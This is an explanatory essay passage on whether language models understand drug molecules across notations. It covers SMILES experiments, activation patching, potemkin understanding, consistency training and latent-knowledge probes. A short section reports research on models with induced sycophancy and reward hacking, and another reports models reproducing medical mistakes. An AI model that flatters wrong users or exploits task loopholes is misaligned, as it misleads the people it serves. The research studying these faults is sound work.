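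All these questions were in ordinary English, and the models had been trained on far more English than SMILES. Unfamiliar notation can make a model inconsistent, but models are also inconsistent when both versions of a question are in familiar language.

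## If answers change with the notation, does the model lack the knowledge?

Suppose a model answers correctly when asked what aspirin treats, but wrongly when the question gives aspirin's SMILES string instead of its name. The model may be unable to read the string. It may not know what aspirin treats, and have guessed correctly when it saw the name. Or it may know the fact and be able to read the string, but fail to recall the fact from the string. A single pair of answers can't show which explanation is right, so Saadi and Wang designed a series of experiments, released in October 2026, to tell them apart.

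### Seven models and 896 drugs

Saadi and Wang took approved drugs from ChEMBL, a public database of drugs and similar compounds. They removed salts, mixtures, duplicates and drugs whose recorded uses they could not score, leaving 896 drugs. Each had a common name, an IUPAC name and a canonical SMILES string. The seven models had between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and two of them, both called ChemDFM, specialised in chemistry.

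Some questions covered recorded facts about a drug, mainly the condition it treats. Others can be answered from the structure, such as whether the molecule contains a benzene ring. The models always chose the most likely token and had to reply with only the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Condition treated: name | SMILES | IUPAC | Benzene ring: name | SMILES | IUPAC |
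|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 38.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 76.7 | 94.6 | 93.2 |
| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | 22.5 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 70.5 | 84.4 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.8 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 58.6 | 86.9 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 57.9 | 80.1 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 43.5 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 71.0 | 84.3 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.6 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 67.7 | 89.7 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 65.5 | 90.4 | 90.5 |

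Saadi and Wang call this pattern a double dissociation, because the common name works better for one kind of question and the SMILES string for the other. If SMILES were simply harder to read, every model should have done worse with it on both kinds of question. Results with IUPAC names resemble those with SMILES strings, although the names look more like words. This is probably because articles about what a drug treats refer to it by its common name.

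For ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, the published figures also show how the right and wrong answers about the condition treated were distributed over the 896 drugs:

| | Right from SMILES | Wrong from SMILES |
|---|---|---|
| **Right from the name** | 15 | 333 |
| **Wrong from the name** | 4 | 544 |

The simplest explanation for the 544 drugs that the model got wrong both times is that it doesn't know what they treat, but the scoring may account for some of them. The researchers discarded any condition that ChEMBL lists for more than 2% of the drugs they considered, because they judged it too general. If a drug treats both a discarded condition and a rarer one, a model that named the discarded one got no credit.

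The 333 drugs are the puzzling ones, because the model answered correctly from the name but not from the string.

### Could the model tell which drug it was?

Some of the 333 failures may be failures to read SMILES, even though ChemDFM-v2.0-14B scored 94.6% on benzene rings. A benzene ring often appears in the string as a recognisable run of characters, such as `c1ccccc1`, which a model can spot without working out the rest of the molecule. When asked for the total number of rings, the same model was right from SMILES only 7.7% of the time, while always giving the most common number would have scored 23.9%.

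Saadi and Wang dealt with this by looking only at drugs that a model could identify from the SMILES string. Given the string, the model had to choose the drug's common name over a wrong one in three multiple-choice questions. The wrong names were those of a similar molecule, a random one and one of very different size. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B passed on 576 drugs. It gave the right condition for 42.7% of them from the name but for only 4.0% from SMILES.

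That test is lenient, because a model that guesses every time will pass on one drug in eight, and a model can also pick the right name by ruling out the wrong one. In a stricter test, the model had to write the name itself. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B did so correctly for 62 drugs. It correctly stated what 25 of them treat when given the name, but only 2 when given the SMILES. ChemDFM-v1.5-8B named 72 drugs correctly, and stated what 14 of them treat from the name and 6 from the SMILES. The general-purpose models named at most seven drugs each, too few for a comparison.

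Saadi and Wang use the term "cross-identifier binding failure" for cases where a model can name a molecule from its SMILES string and recall a fact from the name, but can't recall the fact from the string. Few cases clearly fit this definition. Of the 333 drugs that ChemDFM-v2.0-14B got right only when given the name, it could name about two dozen from their strings. For the other 300 or so, it may not have known which drug the string described.

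### Supplying the name

Given both the string and the common name, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B identified the condition a drug treats 36.3% of the time, compared with 2.1% from the string alone and 38.6% from the name alone. Across the six models tested, adding the name closed between 91.8% and 99.4% of the gap between string-only and name-only accuracy. Saadi and Wang conclude that the models had the knowledge but could not access it from the string. This result adds less than it seems to, because the name-only scores had already shown that the models can answer from the name, and a model given both can ignore the string.

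In a more revealing experiment, each model first wrote a name for the string, and the researchers then put that name into the question, whether it was right or wrong. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B named 7.1% of the drugs correctly. If it then recalled the condition for 40% of those, as it did when given their names, that would add almost 3 percentage points to its score of 2.1%, for a total of about 5%. It scored 4.9%. The same calculation gives about 6% for ChemDFM-v1.5-8B, which scored 6.6%.

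These estimates are rough because the prompts differed slightly between experiments, but they suggest that much of the binding failure disappears once the model has written the name down. A model that reasons at length could write the name down unprompted, but in the main experiments models were asked for only the answer.

### When the name and the string disagree

The researchers also gave the models one drug's SMILES string and told them the molecule "is known as" a different drug. Whether the answers matched the string or the name depended on the question. When asked for the molecule's name, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B repeated the false one 85.5% of the time. When asked what condition the molecule treats, it gave the condition treated by the falsely named drug 32.3% of the time, not far below the 38.6% it scored with that drug's name alone. But when asked about benzene rings, it answered correctly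 for the molecule in the string 95.3% of the time.

A person who trusted the question might do the same, since the prompt asserts that the name and the string belong together. The researchers therefore also asked directly whether the two matched. When the name belonged to a structurally similar molecule, five models rejected it between 17.5% and 43.1% of the time. ChemDFM-v1.5-8B had the highest rate, but it also rejected 34.5% of the correct names, so it could barely tell wrong names from correct ones. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B did best, rejecting only 6.4% of correct names, 36.9% of names from similar molecules and 84.3% of names from molecules of very different size.

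### Moving an internal state between prompts

To find out where the SMILES prompt goes wrong inside the model, Saadi and Wang used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which revises the internal state at every token. The procedure for aspirin would be:

1. The model reads `The molecule commonly known as "aspirin" is primarily used to treat`. The software saves the internal state at the last token after a chosen layer.
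2. The model reads the same sentence with aspirin's SMILES string in place of its name. At the same layer, the software replaces the state at the last token with the saved one and changes nothing else.
3. The remaining layers run as usual, and the software records how probable the model now finds the correct condition.

The score is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the transplant closes:

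recovery = (patched − SMILES) / (name − SMILES)

Each term is the log-probability of the correct condition, averaged over its tokens. If the average is −1 with the name, −3 with SMILES and −1.5 after the transplant, recovery is 75%. The researchers used only drugs for which the name gave a clearly higher average than SMILES, and repeated the procedure at many layers.

At the best layer, average recovery ranged from 76.4% to 138.4% across the seven models. A figure above 100% means the altered SMILES prompt made the correct condition more probable than the name prompt did. As a control, the researchers transplanted the state from a drug that treats a different condition, which made the correct condition less probable in every model.

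Saadi and Wang conclude that the name produces an internal state from which the model can retrieve the fact, and that the SMILES string does not. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show what the state contains. The state comes from the end of the sentence, and the transplant worked best at layers at least halfway through the model. By then, the state may already contain the answer, such as "pain", rather than the identity of the drug. The control can't rule this out, because a state containing a different answer would also make the right one less probable. A better control would transplant the state from a different drug that treats the same condition. If that worked equally well, it would show that the transplant supplies the answer rather than the drug's identity.

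### A repair for one drug at a time

Saadi and Wang also tried to create the missing link through training, with a method they call Binding Self-Distillation. Two copies of a model receive the same SMILES string, and one also receives the common name. Training adjusts the copy without the name to match the other copy's next-token predictions. The training sentences have general endings, such as "is known for", and the researchers supply no correct answers, so anything the adjusted copy gains must come from what the model already predicts when given the name.

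They applied the method to drugs whose use each model could already state when given the drug's name. For ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, that meant 389 drugs. Its accuracy from SMILES rose from 2.1% to 51.4% for the condition the drug treats, and from 0% to 27.6% for the molecular target, usually the protein the drug acts on. Its accuracy on how the drug works rose only from 0% to 5.0%. All seven models recalled more facts per drug after the training.

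The adjustments are stored in a small set of extra weights called an adapter. Each of the 389 drugs needed its own adapter, trained with the help of the drug's name. Saadi and Wang leave molecules not included in the training for future work. For now, the repair is closer to adding entries to a dictionary than to teaching the model to recognise drugs from their structures.

### Does the model have one concept of the molecule?

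The knowledge in these models may be present but unreachable. Or a model may have facts attached to the word "aspirin" and skills that apply to SMILES strings, but no concept of the molecule that links them. What Beckmann and Queloz call conceptual understanding requires an internal feature that connects the different ways one thing can appear, and some of the results suggest that the models lack such a feature.

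In six of the models, Saadi and Wang compared the internal state for each drug's name with the states for all 896 SMILES strings. Even at the best layer, the most similar string belonged to the same drug in only 0.7% to 2.8% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. IUPAC names matched the right string more often, in 13.5% and 15.0% of cases for the two chemistry models. Training in chemistry had apparently linked the two structural notations to each other without linking either firmly to the common name.

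In Searle's Chinese room, telling Searle a new fact in English would leave his Chinese answers unchanged. The researchers ran a similar test on four models with two editing methods. They altered a model's weights so that it would give a false use for a drug under its common name, then asked about the drug's SMILES string. In six of the eight combinations of model and method, the false use did not appear reliably more often for that drug's string than for unrelated drugs. The clearest exception was Llama 3.1 8B with one of the methods, where it appeared for 21.1% of the edited drugs' strings and 8.1% of the unrelated drugs. If the name and the string had led to the same stored concept, the edit should have carried over much more often.

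Both readings fit these results, and they differ partly in what they count as knowledge of a molecule. Frege's astronomer, who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star, lacks one fact, and after learning it can apply everything known about one to the other. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B could state the equivalent fact for 62 drugs, but when given the string, it still didn't use the knowledge it showed when given the name. Of all the results, this one most favours the reading that the model lacks a unified concept, although it concerns few drugs and the model seems to do better after writing the name. Questions that need both kinds of information would be a harder test. For example, a tester could give the model a drug's name and ask which part of the structure is responsible for its effect.

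### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

A model can fail to use what it appears to know even when the notation stays the same. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models to define a concept and then use it. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme but completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then recognises that it doesn't rhyme.

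Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few exam questions can establish that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. They represent a way of understanding a concept as a function f, which labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and write f* for the correct one. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that no person could answer correctly without having f*. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on the keystone but not everywhere else. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

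The experiment tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models first had to define each concept, which they did correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, produce examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The "potemkin rate", which measures failure on these tasks for concepts a model had defined correctly, was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other two. For classification, a rate of 1 means performance at the level of chance, so 0.55 corresponds to wrong answers on about 27% of the examples. On the other tasks, a rate of 0.40 means the models failed 40% of the time.

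The researchers also had each model produce an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept and later judge whether it was an example. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average, with GPT-4o at 32% and o3-mini at fewer than 2%. In a broader automated test, the models answered new questions on a topic and then marked the answers. Their marks were wrong or contradicted their answers about 31% of the time. o3-mini did no better than average in this test, so a model that rarely contradicts itself about its own examples can still do so on other tasks.

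Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would show this combination of right and wrong answers, but they support this with examples and did not give the tasks to people. Students often recite a definition and then misapply it, and the researchers say that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we have seen the student use it. When the researchers required correct classifications as well as a correct definition, the models did only modestly better on further questions. This is stronger evidence that the models' errors are unusual.

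If models misunderstand in ways that people don't, their wrong answers become harder to interpret too. A pharmacist who recognised a drug from its structure but couldn't say what it treats would have forgotten its use. For some drugs, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B recognised the structure but failed to say what the drug treats, yet it could still do so when given the name.

### People depend on the format too

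Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, studied how people reason about problems such as the meaning of a positive medical test. One version of a problem gives probabilities. Of all people, 1% have a disease, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. How likely is someone with a positive result to have the disease? The calculation is:

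(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The other version gives counts, which *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reproduces. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without the disease, 95 also test positive. That makes 103 positive results, 8 of them from people with the disease, and 8/103 is again about 0.078.

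McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled many such studies and found that people solve 4% of the problems when given probabilities and 24% when given counts. Physicians did better with counts in a study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), but reached the right answer only 46% of the time.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that nobody can judge whether the mind lacks a method of reasoning without specifying the format the method is meant to work with. The same applies to a model that fails with SMILES. But changing the format can also change the amount of work. The version with counts requires only one addition and one division, because someone has already done the multiplication. A person who fails with probabilities may have the right method but be unable to use it in that format, or may just find the longer calculation too hard.

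Kozma and Russell (1997), in *Multimedia and Understanding*, studied how well people move between notations in chemistry. They compared 11 experts, from graduate students to professional chemists, with 10 students in a general chemistry course. In one task, they showed participants a representation such as an equation and asked for an equivalent one, such as a graph. The experts were better at this, especially at putting what they saw into words.

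Kozma and Russell treat this skill as part of the chemistry that students need to learn. A pharmacist who can't read structures lacks part of what a chemist knows, and so does a model that can't read them.

### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky popularized the distinction between competence, which is what speakers know about their language, and performance, which is what they actually say and also depends on memory, attention and fatigue. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, a model may have the relevant knowledge but answer wrongly because something keeps that knowledge from reaching its output.

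To use this excuse, someone has to identify the obstacle and show that removing it restores the right answers without giving them away. For ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, the proposed obstacle is a missing link between the string and the drug's name. Supplying the name doesn't reveal what the drug treats, and the model's accuracy could have stayed at 2%, but it rose to 36.3%. We therefore can't fairly say that the model doesn't know what those drugs treat.

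A model's failure is even easier to excuse when the notation is arbitrary. Saadi and Wang repeated part of their study with human proteins, using the accession numbers that identify them in UniProt, a public database. Five models failed to give the correct gene for any of the proteins from the number alone. An accession number contains no information about the protein, so a model, like a biologist, can recognise it only by having memorised it.

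This excuse applies only to knowledge the model shows once it is given the drug's name. It doesn't excuse the model's failure to recognise a drug from its structure, because supplying the name removes the need to recognise it. Nor does it help a chemist whose files contain only SMILES strings, for whom the relevant figure is 2.1%.

The distinction is an empty excuse if any right answer counts as proof of competence and every wrong one as a slip. Someone could insist that ChemDFM-v2.0-14B knows what the remaining 544 drugs treat but nobody has yet found the right way to ask. No result could refute this, since there is always another wording to try. A sceptic can make the same mistake by dismissing every right answer as only the appearance of knowledge.

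*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) treats understanding as a source of robust competence. It holds that much of the concept's value lies in predicting how someone will do on cases they haven't met, whereas a record of past results only describes how they have already done. A claim that a model has a hidden competence should likewise predict where the model will succeed next, which is a reason to reject claims that don't.

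In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction of this kind on factual and mathematical questions. They measured how much a model's internal state shifted when they changed a question's wording, format, context or language, then checked the model's accuracy under a kind of change they had left out of the measurement. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly in their original form, its accuracy after the new kind of change was 83.8% where its internal state had been more stable and 66.3% where it had been less stable. Larger and more accurate models were not consistently more stable, so a high score on the original questions doesn't show how many of the answers would stay correct after a change.

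## If answers agree, what other than understanding could explain it?

Suppose a model classifies aspirin as soluble whether it is given the common name, the IUPAC name or the SMILES string. Its answers may reflect some knowledge of the molecule. But they would also match if the model answered "soluble" regardless of the molecule, relied on a cue present in all three notations, translated every input into one notation it handles well, or had learned in training to give the same answer across notations.

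### Answers that ignore the molecule

A program that calls every drug "not toxic" is perfectly consistent, and Gemma 2 and Galactica apparently did much the same in tests by Inae and colleagues. Counting how often each answer appears would expose this, but it wouldn't expose a program that chooses its answer by hashing a drug's canonical string, because those answers vary from drug to drug.

Another such habit is to say yes whenever a question asks for confirmation. A tester can detect it by asking each question and its opposite. If a model answers yes to both "Is aspirin soluble?" and "Is aspirin insoluble?", and does the same when the SMILES string replaces the name, its answers are 100% consistent across notations but contradictory within each one. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, call this tendency "endorsement bias" and list it as a limitation of their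 consistency tests.

### Cues and errors that both notations share

SMILES strings and IUPAC names both describe a molecule's structure, so some surface features appear in both. A chlorine atom appears as `Cl` in the string and usually as "chloro" in the name, and large molecules tend to have long strings and long names. A model that labels everything with chlorine toxic and everything long insoluble would give mostly matching answers. It might also do better than guessing, since some chlorine compounds are toxic and many large molecules dissolve poorly. But it would label sucralose, a sweetener with three chlorine atoms, toxic in both notations.

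Adding the common name to the test removes this cue, because nothing in the word "sucralose" indicates chlorine. It doesn't remove errors the model learned with every notation. Ohmer and colleagues put more trust in matching wrong answers because training texts in two languages are unlikely to contain the same mistake. That reasoning is weaker in chemistry, where a database may list a molecule's names, its SMILES string and its properties in a single record. If the record gives the wrong solubility, a model can learn the same error for the SMILES string and every name.

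### Translating before answering

A model might also convert the SMILES string into the drug's name and then answer from the name. The conversion takes skill, and a chemist who sketches the structure before answering does something similar. But both answers then depend on the name, so the second is not an independent check on the first. If the model has only memorised that "pain" goes with the word "aspirin", it will answer "pain" for the string too, even if it has learned nothing about how aspirin works.

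Suppose a model translates 80% of strings into the correct names, always gives the same answer for a given name, and matches by luck on half of the remaining yes-or-no questions. Its answers will be consistent 90% of the time, even if it has only memorised a list of answers about chemistry. Consistency can therefore rise as models get better at translating and have more room to reason before they answer, without the models knowing any more about molecules.

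A tester can check for this cause by separately asking the model for the translations. If the model translates before answering, its answers should disagree mostly on the molecules it mistranslates.

### Training that rewards agreement

Yan and colleagues penalised disagreement between notations and got more matching wrong answers with little change in accuracy. In other studies, training for agreement has improved accuracy. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trained models to agree across different versions of a prompt, without giving them correct answers. Their F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy in classification, improved on 9 of 11 datasets. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trained a system that looks up documents before it answers, rewarding only agreement between paraphrases. This raised its exact-match accuracy on trivia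 questions from 42.0% to 51.5%.

These results are compatible with those of Yan and colleagues. Pressure to agree will change a model's occasional different answers to match its usual one, which corrects errors if the usual answer is right and spreads the mistake if it is wrong. Yan and colleagues saw both effects in individual reactions.

Agreement can also rise because a model's answers become less varied. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) trained models to agree across languages and links the gain in consistency to a change in entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. When that spread narrows, answers match more often even if the tester repeats the question in the same language.

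*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) sorts pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right, to separate a real gain in consistency from a side effect of accuracy. It then tests whether training increased agreement after accounting for these differences. On questions with a single right answer, this test measures only false consistency, or agreement on the same wrong answer, because two right answers always match and a right answer never matches a wrong one.

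In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied what happens when training makes bad behaviour consistent. They applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models with deliberately induced faults. One kind resembles a test across notations because it keeps an answer only if the model also gives it in another format, such as step-by-step reasoning or structured data.

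One of the faults was sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong. A user might say that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. The training reduced sycophancy in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often increased it. But the best methods reduced another fault, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting loopholes in a task), in 80% of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that pressure to agree strengthens behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that is fragile. Their further experiments complicate this explanation, because much of the improvement came from retraining the models on their own outputs, with no selection for agreement.

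### Consistent models that make more mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested a different kind of consistency by varying the task rather than the notation. A model had to produce something that met a condition, then judge whether the result met it. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer. It then answered the new question, and failed if it chose any other option. Tests like this matter for automated systems in which a model checks its own work.

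Ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, took 12 such tests. The questions came from five existing collections covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and other professional work. The models also named the concept behind each question, which produced 491 concepts across 3,951 test instances. The table shows average scores for five of the tests, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

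| What the model writes | What it must then recognise | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| An example with a list of attributes, at least one of them wrong | That the attributes don't all fit | 0.91 |
| An example of a concept | That the example is valid | 0.89 |
| A correct answer with correct reasoning | That both are correct | 0.66 |
| A correct answer with faulty reasoning | That the reasoning is faulty | 0.58 |
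| A correct answer with incomplete reasoning | That the reasoning is incomplete | −0.08 |

Randomness explains little of the disagreement. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 instances five times each, and on average 92% of an instance's runs gave its most common result.

They then asked whether the more consistent models were also more reliable. They used 215 mistakes from medical conversations with AI systems, all of which physicians had confirmed. In one conversation, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness, and the model discusses anxiety before giving any emergency advice. For each model, the researchers calculated the share of these mistakes that it reproduced under each of 49 medical concepts, such as triage or epilepsy.

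The main analysis covers 440 pairs of a model and a concept. It fits this equation:

log-odds of reproducing a mistake = β₀ + β₁ × exam accuracy + β₂ × self-consistency

Exam accuracy is the share of medical exam questions about the concept that the model answered correctly. The analysis includes it in order to compare models with similar exam knowledge. The estimate of β₂, the coefficient on self-consistency, was 1.116, so an increase of 0.1 in self-consistency multiplies the odds of reproducing a mistake by e^0.1116, or about 1.12. If one model reproduces 50% of the mistakes, an equally accurate model that scores 0.1 higher on self-consistency would reproduce about 53%. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the "consistency dilemma", because self-consistency is useful in automated systems but was associated with reproducing more mistakes.

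The evidence for it is thin in some respects. The analysis has 440 rows, one for each pair of model and concept, but the association is a difference between models, and there were few of them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview dropped out when access to it ended, probably leaving nine models, since nine models and 49 concepts would give 440 pairs if one were missing. The association is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.036) with standard errors that allow for repeated use of the same models and concepts. However, individual models were not significantly more likely to make mistakes on the concepts they applied more consistently (β₂ = 0.147, p = 0.66).

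The result also depends heavily on the test of incomplete reasoning. Without that test, β₂ falls to 0.617 and is no longer significant (p = 0.24). A model counts as inconsistent on this test if it writes a complete explanation when asked for an incomplete one and then correctly says that nothing is missing. Stronger models may do this more often, so they could have lower consistency scores and also make fewer mistakes. The control for exam accuracy might not remove this effect, because average accuracy was already 90%.

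Endorsement bias, a tendency to say yes, could also produce agreement. In all four tests of reasoning, "yes" is the judgement that counts as consistent, so a model could get perfect scores on them by always saying yes. The low score for incomplete reasoning shows that the models did not generally do this, but some may be more inclined to say yes than others.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also point out that they scored a test only if the model met certain preconditions, such as naming a concept, which may have excluded harder questions. They add that letting each model choose its own names for concepts makes comparisons between models less exact, and that the medical analysis is observational and covers a selected set of known mistakes. The analysis therefore doesn't show that consistency causes errors or estimate how often models make them overall, but it is still a good reason not to assume that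 a model is reliable because its answers agree.

### Searching for knowledge by its consistency

A model may represent the truth internally and still write something false, for example when it repeats a common misconception. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to find that hidden knowledge by looking for consistency in the model's internal states. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), doesn't need any correct answers:

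1. Turn each question into a pair of texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's internal state for each text. Subtract the average state for all the "yes" texts from each "yes" state, and do the same for "no", to reduce the effect of the word itself.
3. Train a probe, a small program that converts an internal state into a probability that the text is true.
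4. Adjust the probe until its two probabilities for each question are consistent with each other and far from 50%.

If the probabilities for the "yes" and "no" texts are p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything, which would be consistent but useless. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

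CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS applied to the same model's internal states was still 83.8% accurate.

Burns and colleagues justify the method by arguing that truth has consistency properties which few other features in a model are likely to share. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the condition CCS uses does not single out truth. Their first theorem starts with any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. The feature could be whether a SMILES string in the question has an odd number of characters. Now define a probe by

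p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms are zero and the probe is optimal. Its answer to every question is h. Under the second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the formula, any probe can be converted into another that scores equally well but gives any chosen set of yes-or-no answers.

Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorems prove only that such probes exist, not that training will find them or that they can be as simple as the probe CCS uses. So they also ran experiments. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, and applied CCS to the internal states of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS was supposed to find whether each review was positive, but its accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, and many of the probes instead identified the added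 word with 100% accuracy.

In another experiment, each prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected something simpler, such as whether two words in the prompt were the same. They also found that CCS gives similar answers to principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which the internal states vary most. That method does not use consistency, so CCS may have worked in the original experiments because truth happened to account for much of the variation in the internal states.

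Burns has argued that only a few features in a model would resemble truth in this way, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a follow-up to CCS, accepts that the most prominent feature left after the second step may not be knowledge.

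### How far should one match raise confidence?

Bayes' rule gives the answer once we estimate how likely a match would be with and without understanding. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model does or doesn't understand aspirin. We expect matching answers 90% of the time if it does and 30% of the time if it doesn't. These numbers are only for illustration. After one match, the probability that the model understands is

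(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Now suppose that someone has trained the model to agree with itself, so that it would give matching answers 85% of the time even without understanding. The same calculation gives

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.51

The match is now almost no evidence of understanding. Training may have improved the model's grasp of molecules too, but the tester would need other evidence of that. A mismatch is also less informative, since it lowers the probability of understanding from 50% to only 40%, whereas before the training it would have lowered it to 12.5%. In the extreme case, a network is invariant by design, so its answers always match and provide no evidence either way.

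The second number in the calculation, 30% or 85%, has to account for every cause of agreement other than understanding. A tester who considers only random guessing will set it too low. The result also depends on the initial probability that the model understands. With the original figures and a starting probability of 10%, one match raises it to only 25%.

### Why a hundred matches are not a hundred pieces of evidence

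Repeating the calculation for every match assumes that, once we know whether the model understands, one match doesn't make the next more likely. With the original figures, each match would then triple the odds of understanding, so ten would multiply them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. But the assumption can fail, because a model that gives the same answer to everything will match every time, for the same reason.

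Suppose that one in ten models without understanding has this habit, and that the other nine match 22.2% of the time. Models without understanding still match 30% of the time overall (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222). Models that understand still match 90% of the time, independently on each question. The table shows the probability of understanding after an unbroken run of matches.

| Matches in a row | If all matches are independent | If one in ten models without understanding always matches |
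|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 85% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 78% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 55% |

In the last column, a longer run of matches eventually lowers the probability, because a model that understands would probably have produced a mismatch by then, whereas a model that always gives the same answer never would. Even if models that understood never produced a mismatch, the probability could not exceed 91% (1/1.1), however many matches the tester collected. More questions of the same kind can't distinguish understanding from a cause that produces a match on all of them.

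### Agreement between different methods

Scientists face the same problem when several methods give the same result. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water and wondered whether something alive in the pollen caused the motion. He then tested particles from other plants and powdered minerals, and they moved too. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach uses this example in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* to explain robustness analysis, which means checking whether a result holds when the method of detecting it changes.

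The biologist Richard Levins described the idea in 1966 for simplified models of nature, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". William Wimsatt expressed it mathematically. If each of n methods has probability p of misleading us, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them mislead us is pⁿ.

Agreement between two notations can be a reason to trust a language model's answer, but this depends on whether its mistakes in them are related. Suppose a model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly in each notation. If its mistakes are unrelated, it will be right in both notations on 49% of questions and wrong in both on 9%. Its answers will then match on 58% of questions, and about 84% of those matching answers will be correct. If it makes the same mistakes in both notations, all its answers will match, but only 70% will be correct.

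Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the models in Levins's method are not independent, because he required them to share a biological assumption. They also doubted that agreement between models could confirm much without new data. The objection about independence applies well here, since the same language model reads both notations, with the same parameters and training. A second answer about aspirin also adds no new measurement of aspirin, although it adds a new observation of the language model.

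Schupbach agrees that independence is the wrong requirement, but he defends the method. Even good experiments can share sources of error. Brown's pollen and minerals were both in water, for example, so the water could have caused the same error in both cases. The minerals were still informative because they ruled out living matter as the cause of the motion. On Schupbach's account, a new method is usefully different if it can distinguish the explanation under test from a rival. He outlined this approach earlier in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*.

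By this standard, another notation is useful if it can eliminate a rival cause. A second SMILES string for sucralose can show that the answer doesn't depend on the order in which the atoms are written. The common name can test whether the answer depends on the letters `Cl`, since it doesn't contain them. Ruling out the possibility that the model gives the same answer every time requires different molecules with different correct answers, whatever the notation. Aki Lehtinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, is more cautious about agreement between theoretical models, arguing that it can support a result by strengthening its indirect links to evidence, without making the result highly probable.

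### Does coherence indicate truth?

Philosophers have had a more general version of this dispute about beliefs. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes that many of them take coherence to be a sign of truth. C. I. Lewis gives the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. We tend to believe them because they would be unlikely to invent the same story by chance.

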